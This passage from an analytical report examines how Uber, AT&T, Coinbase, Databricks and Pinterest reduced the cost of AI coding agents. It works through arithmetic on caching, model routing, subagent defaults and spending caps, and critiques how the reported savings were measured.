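Between February and mid-August, the number of Uber employees using agents each week grew sevenfold, and their weekly requests grew by a factor of 9.4. The average user made about a third more requests, so most of the growth came from new users. Rogelberg reported that Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's technology chief, wrote in August that the number of employees using frontier AI tools had quadrupled. The two figures can both be right, because Medisetty's sevenfold figure counts weekly users of all Uber's agents.

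Total spending has been roughly stable since April. Medisetty also compared costs with one model held fixed, to separate the effect of Uber's own efforts from the effect of changing models. On that basis, the cost of 1,000 requests fell almost 34 percent from its peak, and the cost of a session fell 52 percent. Axios dates the peaks to April and June.

These figures imply that sessions became shorter. The cost of a request can't have fallen by more than 34 percent since June, because it peaked before then. The cost of a session fell by 52 percent, so if both measures cover the same sessions, each session must have had at least 27 percent fewer requests on average (0.48/0.66 = 0.73). Agents may have been finding answers faster, or employees may have been giving them smaller jobs.

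The 34 percent reduction in cost per request probably explains only part of why total spending stayed level. With that reduction, the same spending would cover about 52 percent more requests. Medisetty does not say how many of the extra requests came after April, but if requests grew steadily from February, their number would have risen about 4.5 times between mid-April and mid-August. To keep spending level, the average cost of a request would have had to fall by 78 percent. After the 34 percent reduction, the remaining cost would still have had to fall by about two thirds. That further drop probably came from cheaper models, vendors' price cuts and lighter requests.

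### What Uber changed

Agents can hand parts of a task to subagents. Uber has subagents use a cheaper model by default, because they usually get a well-defined job and the information they need to do it. The main agent uses the stronger model to divide up the work and check the results. Engineers can override the default. Medisetty calls it the more effective of Uber's two default model settings, and it matters more as the share of sessions that use subagents grows.

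Uber chooses the model for each single-purpose automated agent by testing models on that agent's work. Its code-review agent, uReview, checks every pull request. Engineers tested ten combinations of models and settings on past pull requests with known bugs. They measured the cost of each review and an accuracy score called F1, which is high only if the agent finds most of the bugs and raises few false alarms. Uber then switched to a different model, which Medisetty reports was more accurate and much cheaper. According to Orosz, the most expensive open-weight model in the test cost $0.30 per review, while frontier models cost between $0.50 and $2.50.

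Uber also reduced the default reasoning effort to medium. Vendors charge for reasoning at the output rate, which is several times the input rate. In Smékal's trials, the highest effort setting cost nearly five times as much as the lowest, so this default could save a lot on routine work. Medisetty does not give a separate figure for this change.

Another default limits the context by replacing the older part of a conversation with a summary when it reaches 400,000 tokens, even if the model could accept a million. The session continues after the summary, although Axios describes the limit as a cap on sessions. The agent may lose a detail it later needs, and Medisetty does not say how often this happens.

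Descriptions of unused tools took up some of the context. Uber's agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. Normally, an agent loads a description of every installed tool at the start of a session. With more than 100 tools, the descriptions took up 50,000 to 70,000 tokens before the engineer had typed anything, and the agent sent them again with each request. Outside products added to the problem. One office suite had 49 tools, whose descriptions took up about 22,000 tokens. Uber's agents now search a catalogue and load only the descriptions they need, or run a tool with a typed command that needs no description in the context.

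Scripts replaced some repeated calls to the model. To query a database, an agent used to submit the query, check two to five times whether it had finished and then collect the answer, making a model request at each step. A short program can now do all of that and return only a summary. Uber tried five database queries both ways. On the four smaller ones, the script used 55 to 71 percent fewer tokens. The fifth was for 50 complete rows from a wide table, and the script cut token use from 1,431,594 to 900. That query accounts for nearly all the tokens saved in the test, so the savings on the other four are a better guide to everyday work.

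Agents at Uber spent most of their turns looking for information, so its engineers built a searchable map of company data. The map draws on more than 30 internal systems and has 24 million entries, with 80 million links between them. It covers services, teams, past incidents, design documents and the tables analysts have used. In Medisetty's example, an agent with the map found the right table in 38 seconds. Without the map, the same model searched for 20 minutes, started two subagents and wrongly concluded that the data was not available.

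Engineers also see the running cost of their session in the terminal window. A separate dashboard checks their past sessions for 16 wasteful habits, such as using Claude Opus for simple work that the cheaper Sonnet could do, and estimates what each habit cost.

### Prompt caching

Uber changed how long vendors keep its stored context. On most of Anthropic's models, storing context (a cache write) costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the vendor keeps it for five minutes, and 2 times if it keeps it for an hour. Using the stored context again (a cache read) costs 0.1 times the input price. The five minutes start again whenever a request uses the stored context, according to teaching slides from UT Austin.

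Take five turns over an unchanged context, and let one unit be the cost of sending that context once at the normal price. If the engineer waits ten minutes between turns, the five-minute cache expires every time and the customer pays for five writes:

5 × 1.25 = 6.25 units

The one-hour cache needs one write and four reads:

2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 units

| Time between turns | No cache | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
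|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 5 | 6.25 | 2.4 |
| Under five minutes | 5 | 1.65 | 2.4 |

The five-minute cache costs more than no cache when every gap is ten minutes. Uber found that engineers often left sessions idle for longer than five minutes, so it moved interactive sessions to the one-hour cache. It kept the five-minute cache for subagents, which work without pauses. In this example, a single ten-minute gap is enough to make the one-hour cache cheaper, at 2.4 units compared with 2.8.

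A real session also grows, and at each step the agent reads the earlier conversation from the cache and writes only the new part to it, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains. The 100-step session priced earlier added 2,000 tokens per step and sent 10.1 million input tokens in total. With caching, 200,000 of those tokens are written to the cache and 9.9 million are read from it. The table gives the input cost at Anthropic's December prices, assuming the cache never expires.

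| Model | No cache | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $80.80 | $3.98 | $5.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $40.40 | $2.98 | $3.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $50.50 | $6.20 | $6.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $20.20 | $1.49 | $1.79 |

Caching removes 95 percent of the input cost on Fable 5.2, partly because Anthropic charges only 2.5 percent of the input price for cache reads on that model. Fable's listed input price is twice that of Opus 5.5, but with caching the session costs only a third more on Fable.

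The one-hour cache adds $1.20 to the cost of the session on Fable. With the five-minute cache, a ten-minute break after step 49 adds 96 cents, because the cache expires and the conversation has to be stored again. The same break after step 99 adds $1.94. The one-hour cache therefore saves money if the engineer takes one late break or two in the middle of the session. An agent that runs without breaks costs less with the five-minute cache.

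Uber's other changes save less once caching is in place. Loading 60,000 tokens of tool descriptions in every request would add $48 to the uncached session, but only $1.79 with a five-minute cache. The $1.79 is still 31 percent of the session's total input cost of $5.77. Limiting the context to 400,000 tokens helps most when a cache expires, because storing a million tokens again for an hour costs $16 on Fable, compared with $6.40 for 400,000.

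Most companies could not save 95 percent by turning caching on, because their coding tools already used it. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the Claude Code team as saying "we build our entire harness around prompt caching". (A harness is the software around a model that runs it as an agent.) The team treats a low rate of cache reads as an urgent fault. Customers can still save by avoiding cache misses. LeadDev's *Cut AI-coding costs without slowing down* (2026), written by someone at Larridin, estimates that a one-hour cache saves 10 to 15 percent. Larridin sells cost-saving tools, but the estimate is plausible.

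The UT Austin slides apply the arithmetic to a real agent run. The run cost $22.97 with caching, and the same tokens would have cost $130.68 without it. The saving of 82.4 percent is smaller than in the 100-step example because that example leaves out the model's output, which caching does not make cheaper.

Even a few cache misses can be expensive. If 95 of every 100 input tokens are reads at 0.1 times the base price and the other five are writes at 1.25 times, the writes make up 40 percent of the input cost. A sample dashboard in Medisetty's post shows one person spending $4,162 over 433 sessions. The cache hit rate was 95 percent, yet misses cost $1,098, or about a quarter of the total. Some of those writes were unavoidable, since all new text has to enter the cache once.

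Vendors' pricing can also produce savings that appear to come from better management. A company that moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would pay 52 percent less for the 100-step session with a five-minute cache, even if its staff worked exactly as before. Medisetty's figures of 34 and 52 percent exclude this kind of saving because he held the model fixed, but most other companies' figures don't exclude it.

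### Weaknesses in Uber's comparison

Uber measured both percentages from a peak, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. If weekly costs varied at random between 80 and 120 around a constant average of 100, the drop from the highest week to an average one would be 17 percent, even though nothing had improved. Uber's declines are probably too large for this to explain them entirely, but it could explain part of them. The figure for sessions is more doubtful because the data begins only at the end of May, weeks before the June peak, so nobody outside Uber can tell whether a session cost less in March.

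Even when the model stays the same, the average cost per session can change because the users change. The new users include employees who are not engineers, and they may give agents smaller tasks. If engineers' sessions cost $10 and an equal number of new colleagues' sessions cost $2, the average falls by 40 percent, from $10 to $6, even though the engineers' sessions cost the same as before. A growing share of Uber's sessions also start automatically, for example when an agent reviews a pull request or investigates an alert. If those sessions are short, they lower the average too. Medisetty could test this by reporting the costs of employees who were already using agents in February.

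Stable total spending is harder to explain by the arrival of new users, because they add to the total even if their sessions are cheap. Something must have reduced the cost of existing work or slowed its growth. Uber's cap may have contributed, since it overlapped with the engineering changes and there was no comparable group of employees without a cap.

The 38-second search and the five database queries show that each method can work, and it is clear how each one works. But Uber chose the examples, and Medisetty does not report how often the map of company data gives a wrong answer or how many such searches an average session contains.

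There is less evidence on quality than on cost. Medisetty concludes that Uber lowered its unit costs while "improving/maintaining output quality", and the code-review test supports this for one agent. He lists the rate of reversed changes and the time taken to fix incidents among the things Uber tracks, but gives no before-and-after values for them. In its summary of a talk by Uber, the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) similarly says that the company's headline figures, which measure adoption, output and drudgery avoided, "do not by themselves establish software quality". If a cheaper setup let more bugs through, Uber's cost data would show only the savings until somebody had to fix the bugs.

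### AT&T and model routing

AT&T reported larger percentages than Uber, but for a narrower range of work. AT&T relies on model routing, in which software estimates how difficult a request is and sends it to the cheapest model likely to handle it.

Mark Austin, a vice-president at AT&T, gave the best-known figure in an interview with The Information. According to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*, routing reduced the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks "by as much as 56%", while the quality of the results fell by 2 percent. Orosz writes that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56 percent, but Austin's figure was a maximum and covered only those tasks. If they made up 30 percent of the bill, for example, and all of them reached the maximum saving, the bill would fall by about 17 percent.

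Routing is worth a 2 percent loss of quality if it saves more than the extra failures cost. Suppose the loss means two more failed tasks in every hundred, and a task uses $2 of AI. Routing then saves $1.12 per task, so it pays as long as each extra failure costs less than $56, or about 22 minutes of an employee's time at $150 an hour. A poor summary of old code would easily cost less than that, but a subtle bug in a billing system would cost more.

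AT&T executives have also cited savings of up to 90 percent. Andy Markus, the company's chief data and AI officer, gave that figure in July for AT&T's router (Markus, 2026, in *The Tokenomics Equation*). In August he said that switching from closed to open models had saved 80 to 90 percent in certain applications, according to Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*. VentureBeat had earlier reported savings of up to 90 percent from a different design, in which large models directed smaller ones. These are the best results from separate projects, and AT&T does not claim that the savings compound.

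Austin said in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* that AT&T's company-wide use rose from about 8 billion tokens a day last year to more than 45 billion, while costs stayed "relatively flat". The average cost per token must therefore have fallen by about 82 percent.

Open models can explain only part of that fall. AT&T ran about 25 percent of its AI use on them, according to Dow Jones, and 40 percent of employees' queries, according to PYMNTS. Even if 40 percent of all tokens had moved to open models and cost nothing, the remaining 27 billion a day would be more than three times last year's total, and their price would still have had to fall by 70 percent. Cheaper closed models, caching and vendors' price cuts must therefore explain much of the fall. The price cuts would have helped AT&T even without a router.

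AT&T chooses candidates based on Austin's estimate that open models are six to ten months behind the best closed ones. An application built on a closed model more than a year ago should therefore now run on an open one. Such applications accounted for about 25 percent of AT&T's tokens. The company also found seven uses, mostly sorting items into fixed categories, that did not need a language model.

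Switching models in the middle of a conversation can waste money because the new model starts with an empty cache. If an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of context on Claude Fable 5.2, reading them from the cache for the next step costs 4 cents. Sonnet 5.5 has a quarter of the list price, but storing the same text in its cache costs 50 cents. Excluding output costs, the cheaper model would need about a dozen more steps to recover the difference. AT&T's router accounts for this, and Austin said that ready-made routers usually don't.

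AT&T's reported savings may also omit some costs. The company trained its own telecommunications model on more than 400 billion tokens and runs some open models in its own data centres. For these models, it pays for computers, electricity and staff instead of tokens. Neither Markus nor Austin says whether the comparison includes those expenses.

LiteLLM, which makes the gateway software that AT&T's router runs in, published a small test of routing. On 21 programming tasks, LiteLLM's own router and Claude Opus 5 alone each solved 16, but the router cost $14.34 instead of $19.74, a saving of 27 percent. With so few tasks, one more failure would have lowered the success rate by nearly five percentage points.

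### Results at Coinbase, Databricks and Pinterest

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported one of the few reductions in a total AI bill. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that AI spending had fallen by half while token use kept rising, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*. Coinbase had moved to cheap Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, introduced automatic routing, raised its cache hit rate from 5 to 60 percent and told developers to start a new session for each task.

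The caching may have mattered as much as the Chinese models. If a cached input token costs 0.1 units and an uncached one costs 1, raising the hit rate from 5 to 60 percent lowers the average cost of an input token from 0.955 to 0.46 units, a 52 percent reduction without changing models. A company whose hit rate is already 95 percent, as it is for the user in Uber's sample dashboard, could not save as much by caching more.

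Databricks reports in *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues) that tuning the harness and cache settings reduced generated tokens and the associated costs by almost 50 percent, and that its router reduced the average cost of a task by more than 30 percent. If both applied fully to the same work, they would save about 65 percent, because the router would reduce only the cost that remained after tuning. The company saw no loss of quality from the tuning and says that routing roughly matched the quality of the most expensive model available. Databricks makes the gateway software it recommends and offers it free of charge.

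The article also draws on an informal survey of Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp. The companies' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because engineering leaders at all four reviewed the article. One of those leaders, Ty Smith, also worked on the project that Medisetty describes.

Databricks tested coding agents on its own multimillion-line codebase and also found that token price was a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. According to NeuronFeed, Opus 4.8's tokens cost 1.7 times as much as Claude Sonnet 5's, but Sonnet cost more per task, at $2.09 against $1.94. Sonnet must have used roughly 80 percent more tokens. The open-weight GLM 5.2 cost $1.28 per task and was statistically tied with Opus on quality.

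New models can also raise costs. Wendell and colleagues report that Stripe did not offer its engineers Claude Opus 4.7 because it cost more than Opus 4.6 without being meaningfully better. Databricks saw a similar rise in cost from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

The largest saving is on a product for customers. In Pinterest's *Q2 2026 Transcript* (2026), chief executive Bill Ready told investors that open models cost the company less than 8 percent as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. He gave the shopping tool Pinterest Assistant as an example. It answers similar questions millions of times, so Pinterest can train a small model for that job. An employee's coding agent handles more varied problems, so few companies should expect to save 92 percent on it.

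Some companies rule out the cheapest open models because they are Chinese. The Star's *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026) reports that AT&T studies Chinese models but uses American ones such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and that other firms are concerned about regulation and data privacy. Those companies may still benefit from the competition. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with holding down their costs. Any difference between a company's spring and autumn bills therefore partly reflects those price cuts.

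### Spending caps compared with efficiency work

A cap saves money by stopping some use, while efficiency work makes the same use cheaper. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and 95 of them spend $250 a month each on AI while the other five spend $5,000 each. The table compares a monthly cap of $1,500 per employee with a 34 percent fall in the cost of every request, the figure Uber reported.

| Policy | Monthly bill | Share of their earlier AI use that the five heavy users keep |
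|---|---|---|
| No change | $48,750 | 100% |
| $1,500 cap | $31,250 | 30% |
| 34 percent lower cost per request | $32,175 | 100% |
| Both | $23,175 | 45% |

Each policy alone saves almost the same amount, but the cap takes away most of five people's AI use, while the efficiency work takes away none if quality holds. Using both saves the most, and the lower cost per request lets people do more under the cap. A company that plans to do both would disrupt less work by improving efficiency first, though its bill would stay higher until the cap began.

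Caps are much quicker to introduce, because a manager can set one in an afternoon, and they limit the loss from a runaway agent on the first day. Medisetty thanks 32 people for their work on Uber's coding agents, although not all of it was about cost. If they spent a quarter of their time on savings and each cost $25,000 a month, the savings work cost $200,000 a month. A 34 percent saving would cover that only if the monthly AI bill exceeded about $590,000. Smaller companies can still change the default model, reasoning effort and cache duration, which takes far less work.

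Wendell and colleagues found that the companies they spoke to often used hard budgets only as a last resort. They argue that cutting off developers' tools severely reduces their output, and that some heavy spenders produce far more than their colleagues. The LeadDev article calls a cap the wrong response, noting that 91 percent of Coinbase's engineers never reached theirs. But in the example above, a cap that affects only 5 percent of staff reduces the bill by 36 percent. The objection that caps reduce output is stronger, though neither article measures how much work a cap prevented.

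Efficiency changes can also prevent useful work, and this is harder to notice than the effect of a cap. Engineers know when they reach a cap and can complain, but they may never learn that a subagent missed a bug because it ran on a weaker model, or that an agent stopped following an instruction because the software summarised the conversation. Uber and Databricks reduce this risk by testing models on their own past work before changing defaults.

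Databricks combines the two approaches. Its developers can see what they spend and get a warning, which they can dismiss, when the total passes a threshold. Passing a higher threshold can require a manager's approval. Another option is to move a developer to a cheaper model instead of cutting off access. If that model costs a tenth as much, the last $100 of an allowance buys as much use as $1,000 would on the original model. The developer can finish routine jobs but may have to wait for approval for hard ones.

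In October, Uber extended its use of cheap default models to the rest of the company. Constantin (2026), in *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent*, reported that the office agent would run by default on GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs about a fifth as much as OpenAI's top model. Uber had first tried the agent with 1,000 employees. OpenAI and Uber plan to publish how staff use the agent and what results it brings.
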